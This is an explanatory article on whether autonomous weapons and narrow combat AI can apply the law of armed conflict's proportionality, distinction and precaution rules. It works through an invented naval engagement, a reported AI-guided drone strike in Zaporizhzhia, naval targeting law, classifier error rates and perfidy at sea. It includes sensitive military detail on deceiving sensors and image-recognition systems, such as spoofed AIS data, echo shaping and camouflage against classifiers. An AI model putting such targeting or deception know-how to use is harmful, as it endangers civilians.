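# Can autonomous combat AI judge proportionality? Civilian ships, disguised enemies and missile attacks on populated places

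## The systems and the rules they would have to apply

Proportionality, one of the central rules of the law of armed conflict (also known as international humanitarian law), forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. Commanders have so far made that comparison themselves, with help from intelligence staff and lawyers. Armed forces now own weapons that select and strike targets on their own, which raises the question of whether a machine could make the comparison, particularly a specialised combat system that can recognise ships or guide missiles but has no wider understanding of the world.

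In an invented engagement, a fleet defending a port city of 300,000 people faces an enemy fleet in a narrow strait just offshore. A freighter with a crew of 22 has strayed between them, and a fishing boat is drifting towards the defenders' largest ship. The people on the boat may be fishermen, or sailors in fishermen's clothes with a hold full of explosives. Then an enemy destroyer, with the freighter a few hundred metres behind it, fires six missiles at the city. The defenders have four interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles) and about ninety seconds, so they cannot stop every missile, and wreckage from those they hit may fall on houses. They could also fire on the destroyer before it launches again, but that would probably kill some of the freighter's crew.

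Nobody consults a legal adviser in ninety seconds, which is much of the attraction of giving the job to a machine.

### Autonomous weapons and narrow systems

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses this definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The weapon strikes when something in range matches its target profile, a set of sensor readings such as shape, heat, speed or radar signature. The person who activated it therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

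The definition depends on who picks the target, so a weapon that flies without a pilot does not necessarily meet it. A missile that homes in on a ship an officer has already chosen does not. Neither do the interceptor drones that Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026, because the operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage, and the machine does the rest (Outlook India, 2026). A weapon can also be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing vehicle sets them off, with no person making a decision at that moment.

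A narrow system is software built for one task, without general understanding. A ship classifier, for example, takes a radar or camera image and returns a label with a score, such as "freighter, 0.94" (an invented figure). It doesn't show why the freighter is there, how many people are aboard or what would be gained by sinking a warship next to it. Other narrow programs might supply some of the missing information, for instance by estimating blast damage or predicting a missile's path. A specialised combat system would chain such programs together, but it is unclear whether their combined outputs would amount to a judgement about proportionality.

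### From ships' guns to a petrol station

Weapons that fit the definition have been in service for years. Warships carry close-in weapon systems, which are radar-controlled, rapid-fire guns that shoot at missiles in the last seconds before impact. Active protection systems similarly protect armoured vehicles against rockets and shells. Some loitering munitions, which are flying explosives that circle an area until a target appears, can also operate in a way that fits the definition.

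Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, according to the ICRC. These targets are military objectives by nature, meaning that they are military in themselves and not because of how someone uses them. Most autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place, and a human operator watches almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the exception, and they killed and maimed so many civilians that most states eventually banned the anti-personnel kind.

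Under those conditions there is almost nothing to weigh, because firing a gun at a missile over open sea usually causes no civilian harm to set against the advantage of saving the ship. Even a good record with such guns therefore doesn't show that an autonomous weapon would cope with a crowded strait.

The conditions appear to be loosening. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. In August *The New York Times* reported that an artificial intelligence system had guided the drone that killed them, with no human pilot. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news outlet's summary of that investigation, Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators examined wreckage from this drone and others of the same type, the Molniya. They found cameras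 but no antennas for contact with an operator. None of the roughly six drones in the group had transmitted radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The minicomputer from the strike had no encryption, so the experts could view the terrain images used for navigation and examine code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone's makers had trained it to attack.

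The investigators believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software would choose the exact aim point, probably the propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, before reaching the station the drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

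The missing antenna alone proves little about autonomous targeting, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need one either. The code matters more, but the evidence about it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed that the modules in the newspaper's photographs were Jetson Orins, but this does not show what they did. The reporters saw the wreckage of two such drones, though Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article. Russia has not publicly confirmed the autonomous targeting, as Outlook India points out. The account is still detailed and consistent. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, told the newspaper that it was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians under fully autonomous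 targeting.

The three people died because the drone flew badly. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software mistook them for a target, so the case doesn't show how well such software recognises objects. It is better evidence of how far practice has moved from the pattern the ICRC described. The target was a petrol station in an inhabited city instead of a warship, and no operator had a link through which to call the drone back. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware mentions anything on board that could detect people near the tanks. If the software held only terrain images and a list of object types, it had no information with which to begin a proportionality assessment, and the operators had to make any such assessment before launch.

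Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told *The New York Times* that his country had also tested a fully autonomous system, against fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an earlier attack, in 2024, in which a swarm of ten autonomous Ukrainian drones struck a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two combatants. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such an attack is lawful only if someone has made sure beforehand that there are no civilians, and no wounded or surrendering soldiers, in the area.

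Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks, hoping that image-recognition software will fail to identify the tanks.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The rules that users of such weapons must obey are older than the weapons. The most important written version is in *Additional Protocol I*, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Customary law also binds these states. It grows out of what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it, and the ICRC counts the three rules below as part of it.

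The rule of distinction, stated in Article 48, is that attacks may be directed only at combatants and military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as" they take a direct part in the fighting. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If there is doubt about whether something that normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

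The destroyer in the strait meets this test and will continue to meet it for as long as it can fight. Other objects can gain and lose their status as military objectives. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards. Correctly classifying the vehicle as a truck therefore doesn't establish whether it is a military objective. The ICRC wants a treaty that would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, because their status changes least between activation and strike.

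Proportionality is considered only once the target has been found lawful. If the freighter is a civilian ship, no military advantage from sinking it can make it a lawful target. For attacks on lawful targets, Article 51 prohibits any that "may be expected" to cause incidental harm (death or injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects, or some combination) that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule accepts that civilians may die in a lawful attack, and it gives no number or formula for deciding how much harm is excessive. Expected harm to the freighter's crew must be weighed when the defenders aim at the destroyer and the crew are close enough to be hurt.

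Article 57 requires precautions even when an attack looks proportionate. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose means and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it, and refrain from launching if the harm would be excessive. They must call the attack off if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be disproportionate. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it, and where several targets offer a similar advantage they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military considerations. Suppose the destroyer needs ten minutes to reload and the freighter will be clear in three. Firing immediately might be proportionate and still break Article 57, because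 waiting three minutes would have spared the crew with little military disadvantage.

An attack by a weapon with no radio link is hard to call off. The ICRC does not accept that a built-in safety feature, such as automatic deactivation, satisfies the duty to take precautions by itself. Commanders also cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that the weapon they chose made it impossible. If another available weapon would let a person intervene, the law may require commanders to use it.

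### What the attacker expected

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the attacker must assess the harm and the advantage before the attack, and that a court or an investigator must later judge that assessment by what the attacker could have known at the time. Lawyers usually express the standard as that of a reasonable commander, a competent officer in the same position with the same information. If a commander bombs an ammunition depot after two days of surveillance that showed no civilians, the strike may be lawful even if it kills thirty people who had taken shelter in the cellar unseen. If a commander fires at a depot beside a full market, the strike is probably unlawful even if the bomb fails to explode and nobody is killed.

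Ignorance is a limited defence, because a reasonable commander seeks information. The ICRC reads the duty of precaution as requiring commanders to keep collecting timely intelligence from all sources reasonably available up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. An examiner therefore cannot tell from the number of deaths alone whether a person or a machine judged well, and also needs a record of what was known and what could have been found out.

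With an autonomous weapon, it is unclear when "beforehand" ends, because minutes or hours may pass between activation and strike, and lawyers disagree about which of them begins the attack. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that begins at activation, the last point at which a human can assess anything. Before activating the weapon, a commander would then have to be satisfied that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC considers this possible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration. If the attack begins only when the sensors find a match, no person is involved at that point, so either the software makes the assessment or nobody does. States and lawyers disagree about whether the law would allow software to make it.

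An attack can break the rule without being a war crime. Under the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the crime is intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the "overall" military advantage. Because of the word "clearly", the court could not convict anyone for some attacks that violate Protocol I. The word "overall" broadens the advantage that counts to include, under a note in the court's *Elements of Crimes*, one remote from the target in time or place, provided that the accused could foresee it. The statute lists this crime for wars between states but not for civil wars.

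According to another note in *Elements of Crimes*, this crime is an exception to the general rule because it requires that the accused personally made the value judgement that the harm would be clearly excessive. The court must evaluate that judgement on the information the accused had. A commander who leaves the weighing to software may never have made such a judgement. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecution is unlikely where a weapon kills unforeseeably while out of its commander's sight, which seems right given the wording of the statute.

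### Defence, the sea and space

Article 49 of Protocol I defines attacks more broadly than ordinary speech does, as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". The defenders of the port city are therefore attacking when they fire on the destroyer. On the plain wording, they are also attacking when they send an interceptor at an enemy missile, and calling a weapon defensive does not exempt its user from the rules on civilian harm.

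The same article limits where these rules apply. The section of the treaty that contains them covers warfare on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians or civilian objects "on land", along with attacks from the sea or air on objectives on land. It otherwise leaves the law of naval and air warfare unchanged. Protocol I therefore covers missile wreckage that falls on the city's houses, but mostly does not cover the 22 people on the freighter caught between two warships. One sentence in Article 57 does apply to them, requiring each side to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air, in line with its other legal duties. The rest of their protection comes chiefly from customary law. The war crime in the Rome Statute is not restricted to land in this way.

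The rules are even harder to apply in space, because the drafters of 1977 wrote about land, sea and air, and an orbiting station is in none of these. Customary law would have to provide almost all the protection for an orbiting habitat (a habitat is any place where people live, from a city to a space station), but states have almost no practice of fighting around one on which a custom could be based.

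### The judgement, task by task

Applied to the strait, these rules turn one decision into several, and software is better suited to some of them than to others.

1. **Identify the freighter.** The system must tell a merchant ship from the warships around it. There is a fact of the matter here, so developers can measure how often a classifier gets it right.
2. **See through a disguise.** The fishing boat's crew may be posing as civilians in order to kill, which is perfidy and unlawful. An enemy who does this is working to make the sensor readings misleading, and a classifier's score on honest ships may then mean little.
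3. **Estimate the civilian harm.** If the defenders hit the destroyer, how many of the 22 are likely to die? The answer is a prediction, and it depends on knowing where people are as much as on the physics of the explosion.
4. **Weigh the harm against the advantage.** Sailors' lives and the removal of a destroyer have no common unit, and Protocol I does not supply one.
5. **Intercept the missiles.** This is the task that existing autonomous weapons come closest to performing. Over a city, though, the place and moment of interception affect where the wreckage lands.
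6. **Choose whom to save.** With four interceptors against six missiles, some districts will go undefended. The three rules deal mainly with the harm that an attack causes, and they offer the defenders little help in deciding which district that should be.

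## Telling a civilian freighter from a warship in a battle zone

On a clear day, a good camera could tell a freighter from a destroyer at several miles, because the freighter is long and slow, with cranes on deck and no guns. But looking like a freighter does not give a ship legal protection. A merchant ship can become a lawful target because of what it carries, which ships it sails with or how its captain responds to an order to stop, and little of that is visible from outside.

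### When a navy may attack a merchant ship

The ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026) defines a merchant ship as any vessel in commercial or private service, such as a container ship, tanker or ferry. The definition excludes warships, naval supply ships and other state vessels, such as customs boats.

No single treaty sets out all the rules on attacking merchant ships. Naval lawyers usually start from the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), a restatement of the law by a group of experts as they understood it. The manual is not binding on states, though several have modelled their own military manuals on it. It treats merchant ships as civilian objects and allows a navy to attack an enemy merchant ship only if the ship meets the test for a military objective that Protocol I applies on land. It also lists conduct that may make a ship meet that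 test: laying mines or otherwise joining the fighting, carrying troops, resupplying warships, gathering intelligence for the enemy, sailing in a convoy escorted by enemy warships, refusing to stop or resisting a search, carrying weapons that could damage a warship, and transporting military materials.

Neutral ships, which fly the flag of a state outside the war, have more protection. A navy that reasonably believes a neutral ship is carrying contraband or running a blockade must first warn it, and may attack only if the crew then clearly and intentionally resist or refuse to stop. If a neutral ship is carrying military materials for the enemy, the manual permits an attack only where the attackers cannot first get the passengers and crew to safety. A neutral merchant ship does not become a target merely because it is armed. Any attack that passes these tests must still satisfy the rules on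 proportionality and precautions.

An enemy flag settles which list applies, but a neutral flag is accepted only until other evidence contradicts it. Ownership or a charter contract can also give a ship enemy character, and a camera cannot detect a contract.

Suppose an enemy-owned freighter carries grain on Monday, artillery shells for the front on Tuesday and nothing on Thursday. It is probably a lawful target only on Tuesday, though its hull, engine and radar echo hardly change. The convoy rule is even harder for a machine to apply. The freighter in the strait is a few hundred metres behind an enemy destroyer. If the destroyer is escorting it, the defenders may be entitled to attack it. But it could also be a civilian ship that strayed there by accident, and the two situations can look identical on radar.

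States also disagree about the rules. Under the British and Danish military manuals, the listed conduct may make a ship a target, depending on the circumstances. A handbook shared by the U.S. Marine Corps, Navy and Coast Guard (U.S. Marine Corps, 2022) goes further by letting American warships attack enemy merchant ships, with or without warning, for "war-supporting" or "war-sustaining" roles as well as military ones. It exempts innocently employed ships, but its passage on submarines describes such a ship as one used exclusively for small-scale coastal fishing or trade. Maritime powers reasonably differ over "war-sustaining" targets such as oil tankers, according to Defense One (2023).

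Ukraine's attacks on two Gambian-flagged tankers in the Black Sea show why that disagreement matters. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* quotes a report that the ships were empty and heading for the Russian oil terminal at Novorossiysk, and that Ukraine aimed to cut Russia's oil revenue. An empty tanker carries no military materials, so a lawyer who rejects the war-sustaining doctrine would struggle to call it a lawful target. Software could have identified both ships correctly without settling whether it was lawful to attack them.

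Newer expert work has not closed the gap. Some members of the San Remo group broke away to write the *Newport Manual*, but it does not differ noticeably from the *San Remo Manual* on which vessels are lawful targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. The second edition of the *Newport Manual* made no major changes, according to the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025).

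The 2026 conflict between Iran and the United States and Israel has also raised a dispute over which body of law applies. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on Key Law of Naval Warfare Issues* records Iranian attacks on merchant ships inside and outside the Gulf. According to ThePrint, an Indian news site, the Trump administration describes its actions as limited military operations and maritime enforcement, while many of the rules on blockades and attacks on shipping developed around recognised wars between states. Under the San Remo Manual, the law of armed conflict would apply from the moment either side uses force. Commanders or their governments have to settle these legal questions before they switch a system on, because two navies with the same cameras and software could correctly identify the same enemy tanker and still disagree about whether they may sink it.

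### What the sensors can establish

At long range, the freighter first appears as a radar echo, which gives its position, course and speed, and a rough idea of its size. The strength of the echo depends heavily on the ship's shape and the angle of view. A freighter reflects far more from the side than from astern, and naval architects slope a warship's sides to weaken its echo, so a destroyer can appear smaller than a cargo ship. Some radars use the ship's rolling and pitching to build a crude image of where its masts and superstructure stand, which gives a first indication of the type of ship.

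An infrared camera adds a heat image of the ship, by day or night. The funnel and engine spaces stand out against the colder sea, which shows that the engines are running and roughly where in the ship they are. Haze and rain shorten the camera's range, and a hot funnel alone can't distinguish a warship from a freighter because both have one.

The silhouette is usually better evidence of type. Many freighters carry the bridge near the stern, behind a long deck of hatches or containers, while a destroyer has gun mounts, missile launchers and a mast crowded with antennas. But the detail that identifies a warship may be small. In April 1988, during a battle between American and Iranian forces in the Gulf, an American officer searched the haze with large mounted binoculars as the Iranian vessel Joshan approached, nine or ten miles away. Its crew said by radio that it was on a routine passage.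 Weapons and Warfare's *USS Wainwright (CG-28)*, an unsigned history page, describes how he briefly saw two missile canisters on the stern before the haze closed again. He might have missed them if he had been looking at the ship from ahead.

Signals from a type of radar that only warships use to aim missiles are strong evidence that a ship is a warship. The absence of those signals is much weaker evidence that a ship is civilian, because a warship's crew can turn that radar off and navigate with the kind of radar that merchant ships carry.

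Large commercial ships also broadcast their name, type, position, course and speed through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio service meant to prevent collisions. The signal can link a radar echo to a known ship with an owner and a history, but the data may be wrong. Crews enter some of it by hand, and a hostile crew can send false data. An honest captain near a war may also turn the transmitter off to avoid becoming a target, so a ship without a signal could be a warship or a freighter.

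A ship's route and behaviour are most useful for identifying it in peacetime. A cargo ship tends to follow a sea lane at a steady 12 to 15 knots, while many destroyers can exceed 30. War disrupts the traffic patterns that software would compare a ship's movements with. Lanes close, captains turn back or stay near the coast, and a ship that turns towards the defenders may be attacking them or avoiding a shoal.

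Finally, the software compares the combined readings with its target profile. A cautious profile might require a destroyer's shape, a military radar signal and no matching AIS record. Each added condition spares some freighters but also lets some warships through. The people who launch the weapon choose the profile, but which ships match it depends on the traffic in the strait.

None of these cues reveals cargo or intent. A large container ship can carry some 20,000 containers, and often even its master does not know in detail what is in them. Under the older law of naval warfare, a warship with reasonable grounds for suspicion may stop a merchant ship, board and search it, or divert it to a port if boarding at sea is unsafe. A missile fired from beyond the horizon can do none of this. The American handbook accepts such missiles if their own sensors, or targeting data from elsewhere, are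 good enough to discriminate effectively between targets. Information about cargo would have to come from another source, such as an agent who watched the ship load. Under the commentary in the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, attackers should gather and assess relevant information before they attack, and this duty applies in addition to any presumption in favour of a doubtful ship.

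People also mistake civilian vessels for military ones. In the 1980s, a US frigate in the Gulf fired on an unarmed fishing skiff from the United Arab Emirates and killed one of its three crew, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Error Alleged in Gulf Attack*. Witnesses and shipping officials said the frigate's crew had mistaken the skiff for an Iranian gunboat. A fair assessment of a classifier would therefore compare its errors with those of a tired crew working in poor light.

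### Two missiles that struck the wrong ship

The anti-ship missiles of the 1980s worked with far less information than a modern classifier. An Exocet or a Harpoon flew towards the place where its target should be, switched on a small radar in its nose and homed in on an echo. The launching crew identified the target, and the seeker (the homing device in the missile) only had to find the same ship again. Twice in that decade, a missile's seeker homed in on a merchant ship instead.

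The first was the Atlantic Conveyor, a British container ship that the government took over for the Falklands War in 1982. She was meant to ferry Harrier jets and helicopters south, not to serve as an aircraft carrier, according to Think Defence, a British defence blog. On the evening of 25 May she was sailing close to the frigate Ambuscade and the carrier Hermes, according to *The Conveyor's Last Voyage*, when Argentine jets fired two Exocet missiles towards the group.

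The British planned for their warships to decoy the missiles with chaff, clouds of metallised strips that produce large false echoes. The Conveyor would meanwhile turn her stern towards the missiles to shrink her own echo. According to *Atlantic Conveyor*, a history on a personal website, she turned the wrong way. The Exocets hit her, and twelve of those aboard died, including her captain. In the usual account, the chaff had drawn the missiles away from the warships, and the missiles' seekers then picked up the next large echo they met. The history supports this explanation less firmly than it supports the plan and the outcome.

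She was still very probably a lawful target. Under the later San Remo criteria, carrying military materials and sailing with warships would each have counted against her. A defence minister's answer in Hansard (1982), the record of the British Parliament, lists three Chinook and six Wessex helicopters among the losses, along with ammunition, fuelling equipment and tents. There is therefore no obvious legal objection to the choice of ship, but the seekers did not make that legal distinction. They would have received much the same echo from a neutral grain carrier of the same size.

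On 12 December 1988, towards the end of a US Navy exercise off Hawaii, an F/A-18 jet from the carrier Constellation fired a Harpoon missile without a warhead at an old hulk. About 80 miles from the island of Kauai, the missile's guidance system locked on to the Indian civilian freighter Jagvivek instead, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported from the Navy's account. The missile hit the ship's superstructure and killed a 36-year-old crewman.

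The Navy and the ship's captain disagreed about why the ship was there. The Navy had closed several thousand square miles of ocean through a notice to mariners, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation : Missile Kills Merchant Ship's Crewman*. It maintained that the Jagvivek was inside the closed area and had caused the missile to be "diverted". The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said he had followed a course the Navy gave him. He also said he had been advised that he was clear of the danger area 40 minutes before the impact, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988). Navy officials told the newspaper they could not confirm this.

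Both missiles probably worked as designed, homing in on a large ship-sized echo. Neither seeker had to detect a military radar, a gun or a particular hull first. A modern seeker that compares an infrared image with stored outlines could reject a freighter that an old Exocet would have hit. But this would help only if the designers also let the missile fall into the sea when the seeker rejected every target.

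### From an error rate to a list of targets

Developers test ship classifiers on images that people have already labelled. The most familiar measure is accuracy, the share of labels the program gets right, but it can be badly misleading for targeting. It matters more what share of hostile ships the program flags as hostile and what share of freighters it flags by mistake, which is called the false-alarm rate.

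In an invented example, a strait contains 50 ships, of which 2 are hostile and 48 are freighters. A classifier flags 99% of hostile ships and 2% of freighters as hostile. On average it flags 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 hostile ships and 48 × 0.02 = 0.96 freighters, a total of 2.94. About one flagged ship in three is a freighter (0.96 ÷ 2.94 = 33%). If the errors are independent, the chance that the classifier flags at least one freighter is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62%.

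The same classifier labels 98% of the ships correctly, but a program that labeled every ship a freighter, and so never fired, would score 96%.

The problem comes more from the mix of ships than from the software. If 25 of the 50 ships were hostile, the same error rates would produce 24.75 correct flags and 0.5 false ones, so only about one flagged ship in fifty would be civilian. If none were hostile, every flagged ship would be civilian. A commander therefore can't work out how many of the weapon's targets will be civilian from the manufacturer's two error rates alone, because the number also depends on which ships are in the strait that day.

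If two of the 50 ships are hostile, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.04%, or one freighter in 2,400, for only one flagged ship in a hundred to be civilian. They could raise the score at which the program flags a ship, but it would then miss more warships. They could also require an independent sensor with the same error rates to confirm each flag. On average, that would leave about 1.96 hostile ships and 0.02 freighters flagged, which meets the target. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two cameras looking through the same haze at the same unusual freighter will tend to make the same mistake. A camera and a radio receiver are less likely to fail together.

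A classifier's published error rate measures its performance on a particular set of test images. A classifier that does well on satellite pictures taken in fair weather may do worse on a ship seen head-on through smoke by a missile flying just above the waves. The error rate may leave out ships that the detection program missed before classification. The test set may also contain mainly common types of vessel, so errors on a rare dredger or cable-layer, with unusual masts and deck machinery, barely affect the overall rate. Before relying on the figure, a commander would need to know the sensor, viewing angle, weather and mix of ships used in the test, as well as the false-alarm rate for each type of civilian vessel likely to be nearby.

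### Whether the law demands a perfect classifier

One response is that the law does not require a weapon that makes no mistakes. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that the rule of distinction binds the people who attack, not their equipment. A rifle or a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. Commanders have to know what a weapon does badly and keep it away from places where that weakness would make an attack unlawful. An autonomous anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes bulldozers for tanks may be unlawful to use near a building site but lawful to use in an empty desert.

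Wood, who researches military ethics in Hamburg, tests the idea on an invented enemy headquarters in a city. Five to ten civilians work inside, and he assumes that the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone with object-recognition software would kill the soldiers but would also mistake a few mops for rifles, and so kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, so is the drone, and that the duty to minimise civilian harm would oblige the commander to prefer it. (The American handbook recognises no general duty to use the most precise weapon available.)

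Critics might object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone picks them out and shoots them. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and cannot attack anyone in the legal sense. Only the commander attacks, and the commander has directed both weapons at the headquarters.

The argument is persuasive about the headquarters, partly because every civilian whom the drone might shoot is already inside a building that the commander may lawfully destroy. A freighter that a weapon mistakes for a destroyer may be miles from any warship, where no lawful attack would have killed its crew. It is also less clear what the commander has directed the weapon at. Bruun, Bo and Goussac found in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023) that lawyers disagree about whether the "specific military objective" that the law requires can be a class of targets, such as enemy destroyers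 in a given area, or must be one particular target when the weapon is autonomous. Wood's answer applies easily to the sea only if a class of targets is enough.

Even then, the commander has to count the weapon's expected mistakes when deciding whether to launch, because they are foreseeable even if they are called malfunctions. If each freighter in the 50-ship example has a crew of 22, a commander who lets the weapon strike every flagged ship should expect it to hit freighters carrying about 21 people in all (0.96 × 22).

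Wood accepts much of this. He writes that some missions carry risks that nothing can justify, and that a limited system must stay out of them. His defence of autonomous weapons therefore depends on confining them to settings where confusion is unlikely. He thinks naval warfare offers many, because "combat naval vessels have no civilian counterparts for which they could be reasonably mistaken". That is fair for a destroyer and a bulk carrier seen clearly from the side, but less convincing for a gunboat and a fishing skiff, or for a naval supply ship built like a merchant ship. A seeker that receives only an echo may also be unable to use the differences a person would see.

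Confining a weapon to a closed area can also fail. The Jagvivek was hit during a planned peacetime exercise, in or near an area that the Navy had formally closed to shipping. Navies have also declared closed areas in wartime. In 1982 Britain announced that it would regard any ship found without permission in its zone around the Falklands as hostile. The Lieber Institute describes that zone, taken at face value, as an impermissible free-fire zone, and the San Remo Manual applies the same law inside a zone as outside. A declared zone may improve the odds in the 50-ship calculation by keeping most freighters away, but a freighter does not become a lawful target by straying into it.

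The strait fails the test that confusion be unlikely, because the freighter is only a few hundred metres from the destroyer. A missile that homes in on the strongest echo might hit either ship, and a good record in the open ocean would be little help in predicting which. By Wood's argument, the defenders should not fire it there. They might fire one that checks for the destroyer's shape and radar signal and ditches itself if it finds neither, provided they had also weighed the harm that a hit on the destroyer could do to the freighter's crew.

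## Enemies disguised as civilians

Unlike the freighter's crew, who want the defenders to recognise them, the men on the fishing boat in the strait may be hiding who they are. If they are enemy sailors with a hold full of explosives, they chose their clothes, nets and course because they expect the defenders to spare fishermen.

### Ruses, perfidy and false flags

The law of armed conflict allows armies and navies to use some deceptions, called ruses. The U.S. Marine Corps handbook lists camouflage, dummy ships, decoys and the broadcast of a false position over AIS. Article 37 of Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or obliges him to give it, with the intent to betray that belief. A sniper under a bush is only hiding from view, but a soldier who waves a white flag and then shoots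 exploits the enemy's respect for the law. After a few such shootings, soldiers may stop respecting white flags and kill people who are trying to surrender.

An attacker who poses as a civilian endangers civilians in the same way, but an old custom gives ships more freedom to disguise themselves than soldiers on land. Under the *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea*, a warship may fly a false flag until it attacks. The American handbook also lets it disguise itself as a non-military ship if it shows its true flag before going into action. A warship may never pose as certain kinds of vessel, including hospital ships, coastal rescue craft, vessels on humanitarian missions and passenger ships carrying civilians. The San Remo Manual bars military aircraft from feigning civilian status at any time.

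An enemy warship could therefore lawfully approach the strait disguised as a freighter. The men on the fishing boat would commit perfidy if they blew up their boat beside the defenders' ship while still posing as fishermen, but establishing this after the explosion would do little to help the defenders.

Lawyers disagree about some details. The American handbook lists deceptive lighting as a ruse, while a commentator quoted by Lee (2022) calls its use in an attack perfidy because it suggests a protected status. The custom on flags assumes that the enemy can see the flag, but nobody at a target 100 miles away can see a ship hoist its true colours before it fires a missile. It is unsettled whether the ship must also broadcast its identity by radio. *The law of perfidy and ruses of war at sea* (2024) concludes that modern technology has further blurred the already unclear line between the two.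 Software adds another difficulty because Article 37 concerns what an adversary believes. If a classifier misidentifies a disguised enemy and no person ever looks at the image, it is debatable whether anyone held a false belief.

### The Q-ships

In the First World War, German submarines often surfaced to sink small merchant ships with their deck guns to save torpedoes. The British navy responded with Q-ships, decoys that looked like merchant vessels but carried guns behind false panels. When a submarine surfaced, some of the crew rowed away in pretended panic while the gunners stayed hidden. Once the submarine came close, the remaining crew raised the naval flag, dropped the panels and opened fire.

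A Q-ship that raised its naval flag before firing satisfied the custom on false colours. Sending crew away in rowing boats to feign distress is harder to defend, because the San Remo Manual, written decades later, counts launching an attack while feigning distress as perfidy and gives a crew taking to life rafts as an example. A Q-ship captain might have answered that raising the flag ended the pretence before the first shot.

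Q-ships worked because the British knew which ships submarine commanders considered safe to approach. Once those commanders had heard of Q-ships, they had a reason to torpedo small steamers from underwater without warning, which put the crews of real merchant ships at greater risk. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917 mainly for other reasons.

### Lorries, containers and a white aeroplane

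In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine used civilian cover to launch drones deep inside Russia. Its agents had smuggled in small drones and hidden them in the roofs of wooden cabins that looked like normal cargo, according to the Lieber Institute's *Operation Spider Web and Instrumentalizing Civilian Objects* (2025). Russian lorry drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying, took the cabins to petrol stations and lay-bys near four air bases. The roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones took off. Pilots steered them through Russian mobile phone networks, and software flew some along planned routes after they lost their signal. Ukraine says it damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Videos and satellite images confirmed only about 12, according to *スパイダーウェブ作戦の衝撃*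 (山田, 2025), a study by a Japanese air force officer.

The planners of Ukraine's Operation Spider Web prepared for cameras as well as guards. They studied camera angles so that the launch lorries would look like normal warehouse traffic on commercial satellite images, according to American University's *Ukraine's Operation Spider Web upended traditional rules of war* (2025).

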